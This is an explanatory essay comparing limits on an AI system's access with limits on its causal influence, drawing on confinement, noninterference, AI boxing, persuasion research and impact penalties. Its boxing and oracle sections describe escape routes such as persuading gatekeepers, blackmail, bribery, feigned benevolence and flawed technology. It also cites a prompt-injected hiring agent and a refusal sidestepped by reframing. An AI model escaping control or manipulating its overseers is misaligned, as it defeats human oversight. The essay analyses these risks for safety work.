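# Restricting an AI system's access versus restricting its causal influence

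## Access, permission and influence

Limits on what an AI system can do fall into two broad kinds, access limits and influence limits. An access limit is a rule about which channels, tools, data or actions the system may use. For example, it might allow the system to read certain files, or to send text to one screen and do nothing else. An influence limit bounds the system's influence, meaning the difference it makes to what happens, through any route, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline can be any chosen course of events, such as one in which nobody ever switched the system on.

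A system can affect much more than it directly accesses, so restricting its access is different from restricting its causal influence. Computer security researchers discovered this about programs decades ago, mostly while trying to keep information secret, and much of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

### Permission and authority

Suppose a program, A, is permitted only to call a service, B. A has no rights over the company's database, so any attempt it made to write there would fail. B has those rights and writes a new record each time A calls. A therefore affects the contents of the database even though it cannot access the database directly.

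Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permissions from its authority in *Paradigm Regained* (2003). Its permissions are the actions it may perform on objects it can access directly. Its authority includes every effect it may cause, whether directly by permission or indirectly through permitted interactions with other programs. In their example, Alice may read a machine's password file and Bob may not, but Alice may send Bob messages. Once Alice starts copying the file into those messages, Bob has authority to read it, even though nobody has changed his permissions or broken a rule of the system.

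The database example comes from Alan Karp, who restated the distinction in August 2026 on a mailing list about access control. He was answering *Permity* (Nicol 2026), which had proposed one new word to cover both ideas. Karp defined permission as "the ability to invoke" and authority as "the effects of that invocation". A's authority can therefore change while A's permissions stay the same. If B's programmers rewrite B so that each call deletes a record, A gains the power to delete records, but an auditor who checks A's permissions will find nothing new. In Karp's other example, anyone with a browser can see a home page by asking the web server for it, even though only the server and the site's administrator have permission to read the file that holds it. A review of permissions alone would wrongly suggest that the file is a safe place for secrets. Mark Miller complained in the same thread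 that even specialists keep misstating the distinction among themselves.

Permissions still matter a great deal, because tighter ones usually mean less authority. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that both copy one file into another. The command cp receives two file names as text, and it needs access to every file its user can open in order to turn those names into files. With shell redirection, the command cat receives the two files already open and needs no other access. The result on disk is the same, but the authority required shrinks from all of the user's files to two of them. However, a list of permissions does not determine how the programs and people within reach will respond.

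This old problem can arise in more ways with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that has no access to sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. It also describes agents whose reach depends on what the agents they can influence are able to do. A reviewer who checks permissions one at a time can approve every one and miss what they allow in combination.

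### The confinement problem

Miller and Shapiro deliberately left out routes that nobody designed for communication. These were a main concern for Lampson (1973), whose three-page paper *A Note on the Confinement Problem* gave the field much of its vocabulary. Lampson imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data. The customer can already stop the service from touching any other files, but the service might still leak the data to the service's owner, generally without leaving any sign. Confining a program means running it so that it cannot transmit information to any program except the one that called it.

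Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places that the service can write and an outsider can read, either at once or later. A simple example is a file in the owner's directory. A less obvious example uses file locks. Suppose a system doesn't let anyone open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The service can then encode a string of bits by opening and closing a file in a pattern, and the owner's program can read the bits by repeatedly trying to open the same file.

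Legitimate channels are outputs that the service needs for its ordinary business. Lampson's example is the bill. The service's owner must get a copy, and the service can hide data in the figures. A strict format for bills limits the hidden data to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes more drastic measures.

Covert channels are things that nobody meant for communication, such as the load the service puts on the machine. If the service alternates between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, another program running at the same time can detect the change in performance. The signal is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will still get the data through reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

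Total isolation, the obvious way to prevent leaks, would forbid a confined program to call any other program. Lampson called this rule "quite impractical". The program could not even ask the operating system to open a file, since innocent-looking requests like that can leak information, as the file locks show. Forbidding explicit requests would not be enough either, because the operating system moves a program's memory to and from disk and allocates processor time without being asked, and other programs can measure the effects. Lampson settled on a weaker rule, which lets a confined program call others as long as each of them is either confined too or trusted. The operating system has to be among the trusted programs.

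Lampson proposed masking the bill and the load on the machine, which means letting the customer determine what goes into these channels. The customer works out the bill from a published price list, and the service may refuse the job. The operating system makes the load match a pattern the customer has specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic. This may use a lot of computing resources. Lampson mentioned a less demanding option, which is to accept some leakage and limit how much the covert channels can carry. *Confinement*, a set of lecture slides by Hook (2007), quotes Lipner on the subject from 1975. Lipner thought the storage and legitimate channels could be closed with minimal loss of efficiency, but that "closing the covert channel seems to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

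"Closing" a legitimate channel is a slightly loose term. Masking removes only the extra data that a dishonest service might hide in the bill's figures. The owner still receives the bill, reads it and collects the money. A legitimate channel stays open by design, because the arrangement would have no point without it. Anyone who wants to restrict it can only narrow it or take control of what goes into it.

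Lampson's list of leaks omits the answer that the service returns to its customer, because that answer is by definition not a leak. Lampson did note that a service might harm the customer by not performing as advertised. He saw no general technical remedy short of certifying the program, but observed that the customer would at least have the wrong answers as evidence. That treatment was reasonable for a rented program in 1973. An AI system, however, may affect the world mainly through the answers it returns, because people read them and act on them.

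### Noninterference

Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, avoided the need to list every channel by starting from what users can see. They defined noninterference, which holds when what one group of users does has no effect on what another group sees.

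The definition comes with a test. Write down every command that all the users gave, in order, and call the list w. Then delete the commands that came from G, which leaves a shorter list, purge(w). If out(u, w) stands for what user u sees once the machine has run through w, then G does not interfere with H when

out(u, w) = out(u, purge(w))

for every user u in H and every possible list w.

Let G be Alice and H be Bob, on a machine where both can look up file names. Alice creates a file called F, then Bob asks whether F exists and gets the answer yes. If we delete Alice's command and run the rest again, Bob gets the answer no, so Alice interferes with Bob. For the machine to pass, Bob would have to get the answer no whatever Alice had done. Goguen and Meseguer derive this result for a file that did not exist at the start. If Bob can look up the free disk space, that figure would also have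 to stay the same whatever Alice did, as would anything else on Bob's screen.

Noninterference is therefore an influence limit set at zero. The baseline is the same run of the machine without Alice's commands, and the condition fails if what Bob sees differs by even one character in any possible run. The limit applies in only one direction, so Bob may still interfere with Alice.

Noninterference rules out indirect influence as well as direct influence. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, showed that if Alice must not interfere with Carol, she may not do so through Bob either, even where the policy lets Alice influence Bob and Bob influence Carol. Rushby objected that access rules describe a mechanism, and so give no guidance where that mechanism is inadequate. Noninterference instead specifies the required result and allows any mechanism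 that achieves it.

The word "effect" in the definition means causal effect. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues proved in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) that one party interferes with another exactly when its inputs can have a causal effect on the other's outputs while all other inputs stay fixed. Correlation is not enough, as an example in McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* (1990) shows. A system copies each entry into a secret audit file before writing it to a public one. The public file always matches something the audit file held a moment earlier, but the audit file did not cause the match, and no secret has leaked.

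Interference can also happen when nobody learns anything. In an example from Purdue University's *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, the system combines one user's message with another user's random string and sends the mixture to a third user, who cannot work out the message from it. The mixture still changes when the message does, so the system fails the noninterference test. The lecture suggests that noninterference may therefore be too strong a requirement. That seems right if the aim is secrecy, but if the aim is to limit influence, the test has detected a real effect.

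### Why useful systems need exceptions

A limit of zero rules out much of what people want computers for, including password checks. Suppose the owner of an account sets the password to "heron", and a stranger types "heron" and gets in. If the same steps are run without the owner's command, the machine refuses "heron". The owner's secret has changed what the stranger sees, so the check fails the test. It would fail even if the stranger never guessed right, because each refusal rules out one possible password. Any login screen that can tell the right password from a wrong one will fail in the same way.

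Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, give this example along with others, such as a statistics office that publishes the average of a secret list of salaries. They and others in the field use "declassification" to mean the deliberate release of sensitive information. Noninterference requires that an outside observer see the same thing under any two possible values of a secret, s and t. One way to state an exception precisely is to choose a function r that gives the part of the secret that may be released, and to require the same view only when r(s) = r(t). If r is the average salary, two lists with the same average must look identical from outside, but lists with different averages may look different. The rule is equivalent to noninterference when r has the same value for every secret, and it forbids nothing when r returns the secret itself.

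The choice of r determines what information is released. Sabelfeld and Sands also consider who releases it, where in the system, and when, and they show how a rule that covers only one of these can fail. Suppose a shop may reveal four digits of a credit card number at each purchase, for its records. An attacker who can choose which four can learn the whole number in a few purchases. Rushby's encryption controller restricts where information is released. Messages may reach the network only through the encryption unit or through a bypass that carries the address headers. Rushby admits that deciding what those two components should let through is a separate problem.

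Large language models, the text-generating systems behind current chatbots and agents, have made the exceptions harder to define. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) argue that noninterference is too strong a target for agents built on such models, because any token (a word or piece of a word) may weakly affect any later one. A system that labels data as trusted or untrusted and carries the labels forward cautiously soon labels nearly everything untrusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) does prove a noninterference theorem for every agent written in its programming language, with the model as one component. But if Štorek and colleagues are right about label-based defences in general, such a guarantee is likely to make the agent much less useful unless somebody grants exceptions.

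They propose measuring the flow and acting only when it is large. In one example, an applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the hiring agent obeys. They estimate that 82 bits flowed into the recommendation from the planted instruction, 27 from the employer's own criteria and 16 from the rest of the text. These figures describe small changes around one prompt, so they are not a general measure of influence, but they do estimate how much each source influenced the recommendation rather than only whether it did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly suggests labels that record how much information an output carries about each source.

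Even a carefully drawn exception governs only the release, not what happens afterward. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running AI agents, ties each release to one actor, one destination and one payload, and allows it only once. It disclaims both noninterference and any control over a recipient after delivery.

### Boxes and oracles

The strictest access limits discussed in AI safety are boxing and the oracle restriction. Boxing means running an AI system in isolation with tightly restricted inputs and outputs, for instance on a computer with no network connection and a single text window. An oracle is an AI system whose only permitted action is to answer questions. A cautious developer could apply both limits at once, since boxing restricts the system's surroundings and the oracle restriction limits its permitted actions. In Lampson's terms, a good box closes the storage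 channels and narrows the covert ones, leaving the oracle's answers as the legitimate channel. An oracle fails Goguen and Meseguer's test as soon as its answers vary and somebody reads them, because deleting the answers changes what the reader sees.

In a closed machine, access rules can enforce a limit on influence when that limit is zero. Rushby proved that noninterference follows from a table of who may read and who may alter each storage location, provided that the machine enforces the table and the table fits the policy in two respects. First, if Alice may alter a location that Bob may read, the policy must already allow Alice to influence Bob. Second, anyone Alice may influence must be able to read whatever Alice can read, since Alice might pass it on.

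The proof covers only what lies inside the model. Goguen and Meseguer noted that users can presumably get information in other ways, outside the system, which they did not attempt to describe. Much of what a reader does with an oracle's answer also happens outside the system. Limiting an oracle's influence to zero would defeat its purpose, because an answer has to make some difference to be worth asking for. It is unclear whether a rule about channels can still be rewritten as a rule about effects when a person receives the output and some influence must be allowed.

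## Why a system that can only write text still acts on the world

Even a perfect box leaves an oracle with some influence, because people read its answers and act on them. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People use the system because its outputs can change what they do.
2. What people do changes the world.
3. So any channel worth having carries influence.

The word "can" matters in the first premise because a channel can be worth having even when its answer changes nothing, provided that a different answer would have changed something. Suppose an engineer who is about to build a bridge asks an oracle whether the design is sound, and the oracle says yes. The engineer then builds the bridge as planned, so almost nothing differs from a world without the oracle. But the engineer had a reason to ask only because a no would have stopped the work. Noninterference likewise covers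 every possible run, not only the one that occurs.

Influence includes effects that pass through other people's decisions, so the second premise holds even though the engineer builds the bridge and the oracle does not. That difference matters for responsibility, but the oracle still acquires authority through the engineer, who holds the permissions, as Karp's program A did through service B. The premise doesn't specify how large the change is, which depends a good deal on who the reader is and what they control.

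### From Vinge's prisoner to Alice

Versions of this argument predate the research on oracles. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked at home, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge wrote that the prisoner, over what would feel like years, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free (quoted in *satchlj's Shortform*). Vinge was disagreeing with Eric Drexler, who held that people could confine such a machine, examine its results and use them safely.

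The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a stricter box in a 2009 talk. According to a blog post about the talk, *The leakproof singularity* (2009), developers would create AI inside a simulated world and give it no input from outside. People would watch the simulation, but the AI must not be able to detect their reactions, because it could use them to manipulate people into letting it out. This keeps outside information from reaching the AI, but the observers can still act on what they learn by watching.

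In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains why. Its box could be a metal cage that blocks radio signals, surrounded by explosives and buried in a concrete bunker, with no moving parts that the AI could control. An oracle in that box could still talk people into releasing it, give them brilliant technology with hidden flaws, or become so important to the economy that nobody dared to turn it off. The paper describes boxing as restricting an AI's "means of influencing the world". The bunker removes many of those means, but it does not limit the effects of the oracle's answers.

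*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) argues that even a perfectly confined AI can affect the world through its answers. The paper lists ways an oracle might gain more control, including blackmail, bribery, pretending to be benevolent, and giving answers whose subtle effects eventually lead to its release.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's formal model, the oracle chooses one output from a list. Most outputs just end the episode, but at least one, called e, eventually frees the oracle and earns it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward will therefore choose e. This follows directly from assuming that e exists, so the model is not evidence that any real sentence would have that effect. They acknowledged that nobody knew how easily an AI could manipulate people through answers. They assumed the worst because a design that is safe in the hardest case should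 also be safe in easier ones.

An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, can have large effects without leaving its box. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, give an example in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* describes an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice. The developers hope that it will produce extraordinary new technology through her. Because no human could build this technology alone, Alice almost certainly has to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand, which lets the AI act physically through her.

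Yudkowsky and Soares add that it is easy to stop an AI from affecting the world, for instance by burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them, but that such an AI is "safe but useless". They argue that it stops being safe once people let it affect the world in order to get some use out of it. They also think it likely that a clever enough AI could persuade even the most paranoid gatekeeper, but they say people often mistake that narrower claim for their argument.

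They also consider the debate rather dated, because AI companies now connect their systems to the internet, let them run code and give them access to users' email. The text-only oracle is still worth studying as the limiting case, because if a system confined to one text window has influence, one with a browser and an email account has at least as much.

### From text to effect

Text can affect the world when it persuades a reader, when a reader follows plausible advice they cannot check, or when an answer changes the event it describes. The last two can happen without anyone manipulating the reader, and persuasion can be honest.

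Arguments about boxing usually focus on the worry that the AI will persuade its gatekeeper to release it. A determined gatekeeper has some defence against this, because they can keep refusing.

Alice wants the technology, so refusing to follow the instructions does not help her. But she has no way to find out whether the device does anything besides what she asked for. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to understanding a machine built by an advanced alien race that has a strong incentive to trick its users. The problem exists even without that incentive, though the incentive makes it worse. Suppose a chemist asks for a cheaper catalyst and receives one that works well but, over ten years, releases a by-product that nobody thought to test for. The oracle may have aimed only to answer the question, but the by-product is still part of its influence.

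Advice can do harm even when it is accurate and the reader understands it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) starts from an exchange with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5. The model refused to suggest ways of making a coworker unhappy. When the user claimed to expect such treatment from a coworker and asked what to look out for, it listed tactics with examples, and anyone who wants to upset a coworker can ask the same question.

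Mattsson and colleagues then looked for a way round the problem, using a game-theory model in which a defender's gain is an attacker's loss. Both know the payoffs but may lack the computing power to work out their best strategies. A much more powerful AI gives advice that both can read. Mattsson and colleagues proved that if the advice always enables the defender to find their best strategy, it also always enables the attacker to find theirs. The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve systems of linear equations and every problem the defender can solve.

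In the proof, an attacker who knows the defender's best strategy can work out which of their own moves do best against it. The attacker's best strategy uses only those moves, mixed in proportions that make all the moves in the defender's strategy equally good for the defender. In all but exceptional games, these conditions give a set of linear equations with exactly one solution. Mathematicians generally believe that solving such equations is easier, in a technical sense, than solving the whole game. An attacker who learns what the defender was advised to do can therefore skip the hard part of the problem, even though the advice was entirely true and nobody manipulated anyone.

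The theorem applies only when the AI cannot tell its readers apart and cannot advise one of them in private. A simpler example shows how much privacy can matter. Treasure is hidden in one of two places. A defender and another player each pick one place to search, and they split the treasure if they both find it. Without advice, each player gets half the treasure on average. If the AI tells only the defender where to look, the defender's average rises to three quarters. If it tells both, each gets half, the same as without advice.

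An answer can also change what it describes. For example, a forecast that a share price will rise can lead investors to buy the shares, which pushes the price up. This can happen even if the investors are not gullible and the forecast is not meant to deceive them.

An oracle can affect the world even when it writes nothing. In another of Mattsson and colleagues' games, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker does not know which. Without an AI, the attacker's best choice is a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2 in either case. In a second version, an AI knows the defender's strength, can prove it publicly and always acts in the defender's interest. When the defender is strong, the AI announces it, the attacker does not attack and the defender gets 3. When the defender is weak, the AI stays silent, because revealing the truth would prompt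 a major attack. But the attacker knows that the AI would have announced a strong defender, so they infer from the silence that the defender is weak and launch the major attack, which leaves the defender with -10.

The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to -3.5, and the whole loss comes from the case in which the AI sends no message. An auditor who read the AI's output in that case would find nothing, but comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the AI had never been installed would reveal the harm. The loss would disappear if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing in either case, which this AI cannot do.

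### Evidence on persuasion

For many years, the best-known evidence that text alone could free an AI came from role-playing games. Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in a private text chat while another person played the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours and would receive $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for not letting the AI out. Yudkowsky won both games, in March and July 2002. The later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* reports that Yudkowsky played three more games, in which people had offered stakes of thousands of dollars, and won the first but lost the other two. Another player, Justin Corwin, won many games but not all, according to the wiki page *AI boxing containment*.

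These games establish very little. Yudkowsky won three out of five, and the rules kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can tell what persuaded the gatekeepers or whether it would work on other people. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They still count against the claim he set out to test, that no gatekeeper who had resolved to refuse would ever give in.

The rules also excluded Alice's situation. Only a voluntary decision to release the AI counted as a win, so the AI player had not won even if the gatekeeper accepted a blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device that a real AI could obviously use to escape. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* describes one such game. The player had designed nanobots, the gatekeeper's engineers had approved them, and they were already in the atmosphere. The game continued under the rules, though the player remarked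 that in real life this would be much like having an AI out of its box.

There is now much stronger evidence on whether AI can persuade people through text, although it concerns ordinary opinions and small donations rather than releasing an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. All four were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plans before collecting any data. Each participant chatted with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. In three of the experiments, the persuader argued for a position on one of ten British policy issues, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, which provided a baseline in the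 sense used here.

Across the first two experiments, the AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points compared with the control group. Champion debaters did 6 points worse than the AI, even though they had chosen their issues, researched them in advance and practised, and stood to win £1,000 bonuses. Debaters then used a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments, but they still did about 4 points worse. In the third experiment, 19 professional canvassers, half of whom had held around 10,000 or more such conversations, did 5.9 points worse than the AI.

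The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years, increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. People often return to the same chatbot, and it is not yet clear whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect.

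The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about matters in which most of them had little at stake, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. A gatekeeper who has good reason to expect manipulation may be much harder to persuade, so a 14-point shift on a policy question is not an estimate of how often an AI could convince a gatekeeper to release it. The experiments are still good evidence for the general argument, because the AI systems could only send these people text, and they changed what the participants thought and how much money they gave away.

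Another result suggests that persuasion and unchecked advice overlap. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. If people cannot tell which claims are false during a 14-minute chat about public policy, they will probably do no better with the details of an unfamiliar technology.

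### What a text-only limit still achieves

The argument shows that every useful channel has some influence, but there is direct evidence that some have more than others. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI systems to roughly the message length and reply speed of a human debater. The average message fell from 294 words to 55, and the delay before each reply rose from under a second to about a minute and a half. The AI's persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, which put it level with the coached debaters.

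The slower AI was probably less persuasive because it conveyed less information. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. The experiment changed length and delay together, so their separate effects are unknown. But restricting the channel, without any rule about persuasion, removed nearly a third of the AI's persuasive effect and left most of it in place.

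*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* gives several reasons to build the box anyway, the most straightforward being that it removes real dangers. An AI with access to a factory would have many ingenious ways to escape, but one in a well-designed physical box could escape only with human help. Developers can then add other precautions, such as asking only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, and thoroughly checking a random sample of the answers. After perhaps a thousand checks, they would have a good estimate of how far to trust the rest. This is sensible, but it doesn't help with Alice's questions, which she asks because nobody can solve them. The paper also acknowledges that limiting how much an oracle can output does not stop it from steering people through the content of its answers.

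The paper also argues that a safe oracle should be easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to share their own values, and specifying those values precisely would take enormous detail. The paper suggests that all of them could agree that an oracle is safe if it stays in its box and answers accurately. They do seem likely to agree about the box, but the paper seems too optimistic about the answers. An accurate answer can help one reader harm another, as the theorem about attackers and defenders shows, so groups that disagree about values will also disagree about which accurate answers an oracle should give.

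*Thinking inside the box* concludes that an oracle "might be safer" than unrestricted AI, whereas the companion paper calls oracles "strictly safer". The more cautious wording is easier to defend. A system that can only answer questions has fewer options than the same system with a robot arm as well, so it cannot do more as long as people treat it the same way. But if developers trust the oracle's answers more because it is in a box, or let it work on riskier problems, they could restore some of the influence that boxing removed.

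Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that any remaining safety disappears as the answers become more useful. An oracle that designs a new industry has far more influence than one that recommends a restaurant, even if both use the same text window. This is a serious objection to relying on access limits for very capable systems, because the limits stay the same while the influence grows.

However, usefulness and danger do not have to rise at the same rate. Much depends on whether the reader can check the answer, as Drexler was counting on them to do. If an oracle writes a mathematical proof and a separate program verifies every step, the reader doesn't have to trust the oracle that the proof is valid. The proof may still have large effects, for instance if it leads to a way of breaking a widely used code, but they won't come from a hidden error in the reasoning. No comparable check exists for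 a new drug or a new kind of factory, so the objection still mostly applies to them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that there are no hands "that can be wielded only for good purposes". This goes further than the original argument, which shows only that a useful channel has some influence and leaves open whether anyone can direct that influence towards good ends. The theorem about public advice supports their claim in one setting. Mattsson and colleagues also give a counterexample in another, where the players lack information rather than computing power. Their game has four equally likely situations. Only the defender's choice affects the result in two of them, and only the attacker's does in the other two. If the AI always publicly reveals the situation, each side wins whenever its own choice matters, so the defender wins half the time, which is no better than with no advice.

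If the AI instead reveals the situation only when the defender's choice matters, the defender wins all of those games and half of the rest, which raises the total to three quarters. The attacker reads every message but gains nothing, so the more selective channel gives the AI influence that helps only the defender. To choose what to reveal, the AI's designers had to work out what each player would do with the information, which they could not have learned from a rule about the channel alone.

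## Measuring influence against a world without the system, and penalising it

Designers could give a system a reason to keep its effects small through every channel, instead of restricting the channels themselves. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein 2015, posted online in 2017) sets out the most direct proposal of this kind. It concerns a very powerful AI with a simple goal. An AI told to filter spam could succeed by shutting down the internet, and one told to cure a patient's cancer could kill every cell in her body. Designers could list the side effects to forbid, but the list would have to grow with the AI's power, and a single omission could be disastrous. A general preference for small effects might cover what the list omits.

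In their proposal, the AI maximises

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R is a penalty for impact, and μ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The task score u has an upper limit, which the AI can come close to without much difficulty. Without that limit, a large enough gain on the task could make up for any amount of damage.

### A world in which the switch fails

R compares the world with a baseline in which nobody managed to turn the AI on. To make the baseline definite, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine sending the "on" signal down a wire that runs through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The AI has a low impact if the world given X is much like the world given ¬X.

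The signal must have some chance of failing, because the probability of an outcome given ¬X is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of ¬X. If the signal could never fail, the divisor would be zero and there would be no baseline. But the designers can make the chance as small as they like. If the signal fails once in a million times, the AI will almost certainly run, and it can still estimate what the world would have been like without it.

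People who saw the signal fail would probably try again, so the AI has to leave later attempts out of the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein also put the AI in a box, to hide whether it is running rather than to contain it. If people could see that it was running, the two worlds would differ before it had done anything.

They chose ordinary conditional probability for simplicity, and noted that a causal comparison might be better for anyone who mainly cares about the effects of turning the AI on. The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose the signal failed only during city-wide power cuts. Then ¬X would be evidence of a power cut, the baseline would be a dark city, and the AI would be penalised because the lights were on. With the proposed switch, the two comparisons should nearly agree, because random fluctuations in a gas have almost no connection with anything else. If the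 switch were less random, R would measure something other than influence.

### Three measures of impact

Any physical event slightly changes everything that comes after it, so a rule as strict as noninterference, which allows no difference at all, would leave the AI nothing to do. R has to pick out the differences that matter. Armstrong and Levinstein's main suggestion is to describe the world by a long list of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night sky at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if every quantity on the list is the same. If V stands for one full set of values, the penalty is

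R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

which is the largest change in the probability of any one set of values.

For example, suppose an AI runs a paperclip factory and the list has only two quantities, the price of steel and the region's electricity use, each of which can be normal or high. The AI is considering a modest plan to improve the machines and an ambitious plan to buy up most of the region's steel. These invented figures give the probability of each outcome a year later.

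| Steel price and electricity use | AI never starts | Modest plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Only steel high | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Only electricity high | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Both high | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

The modest plan changes no probability by more than 0.01, so its R is 0.01. The ambitious plan reduces the probability of both staying normal by 0.63, so its R is 0.63. Suppose the task score is 0.6 for the modest plan, 1 for the ambitious plan and 0 for doing nothing. With μ = 1, the modest plan scores 0.59 and the ambitious plan 0.37, so the AI picks the modest plan and improves the machines. With μ = 0.5, the modest plan scores 0.595 and the ambitious plan 0.685, so the AI picks the ambitious plan. The AI picks the modest plan for any μ between about 0.65 and 60, and does nothing if μ is above 60.

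Armstrong and Levinstein wanted millions or even billions of quantities because they thought an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. But this formula gets weaker as the list grows. For example, 20 independent yes-or-no quantities, each equally likely to go either way, can combine in about a million ways, each with a probability of about one in a million. If the AI decides one of them, such as the winner of an election, and leaves the other 19 alone, half of the combinations become twice as likely and the other half become impossible, but no probability changes by more than one in a million. R is therefore almost zero even though the AI has chosen the winner. Adding up the sizes of the changes would fix this, since they total 1, and so would comparing each quantity separately. Armstrong and Levinstein said that softer versions of the maximum could work, but with a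 long list some such change is essential.

Their next measure is how much it would matter to learn whether the AI had been turned on. It uses a large set of utility functions, which score how good a future is, chosen to cover roughly everything people care about. For each function, the AI estimates the expected score given X and given ¬X, conditioning both estimates on various other facts about the world. R is the largest difference between the two expected scores for any function. If knowing X makes little difference to any score, the AI's impact is low by this measure. This brings human values back in, but only as a list of things someone might care about, so nobody has to decide which are right.

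The last measure judges an AI's impact by how easily its existence can be detected. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of them remains, they probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner trying to work out whether the AI ever ran, who receives randomly chosen data about the world, perhaps 50 years from now, until the evidence favours one answer by ten to one. The reasoner would need only a small fraction of the data if the AI had reshaped the world, but might need nearly all of it if the AI had changed little. Their formula sets R equal to that fraction, which would penalise the least detectable AI most. To work as a penalty, R would have to fall as the fraction rises.

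### Foreseeable and actual effects

All three measures compare probabilities rather than actual outcomes, and an election example shows why. On the morning of a very close election, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, partly for that reason votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by that vote. The AI changed who governs, but nobody could have predicted it, and in an election that close many trivial things could have changed the result. Before breakfast, Alice's chance of winning was practically the same whether or not the AI was on, so Armstrong and Levinstein conclude that the breakfast should count as low impact.

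This seems right for an AI that cannot predict the voter. If the AI can, it can choose the winner by choosing the breakfast, and a measure based on its own forecast would count that as a large effect. The same act can therefore count as high or low impact depending on what the AI knows.

Yudkowsky's wiki article *low impact* raises a concern about this, asking whether an AI could release poison into the environment as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. The measures above partly handle this case. An AI that cannot name the victims can still foresee that more people will die, so it will be penalised if the number of deaths is on the list. But if the AI has never found out that the chemical is poisonous, it foresees no deaths and incurs no penalty. A penalty on foreseeable effects therefore depends on the accuracy of the AI's forecast, and it could even reward an AI for not looking into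 the consequences of its plans.

### Four choices that any such measure must make

Measuring impact this way requires choosing a baseline, a set of variables, a time horizon and a forecaster. Each choice can go wrong even if the other three are sensible.

A baseline can hide an effect if something else would have caused it anyway. *Low impact* describes two AIs with the same task, each ready to take over if the other stops. Each calculates that the world would be almost the same without it, because the other would have done the work. Both therefore score almost no impact, even if together they have changed a great deal. Armstrong first noticed this problem, and he and Levinstein suggested making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. They described this as a patch for one problem and did not claim that there were no others.

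*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives an example of a penalty based on the wrong variable. An AI runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste it releases. One way of making the product gives off a small amount of toxic waste, and another gives off a larger amount of oxygen. The AI picks the toxic one. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because it can only make the plant produce less or stop. Somebody has to tell the AI that a kilogram of toxic waste is worse than a kilogram of oxygen, but a general measure of impact was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

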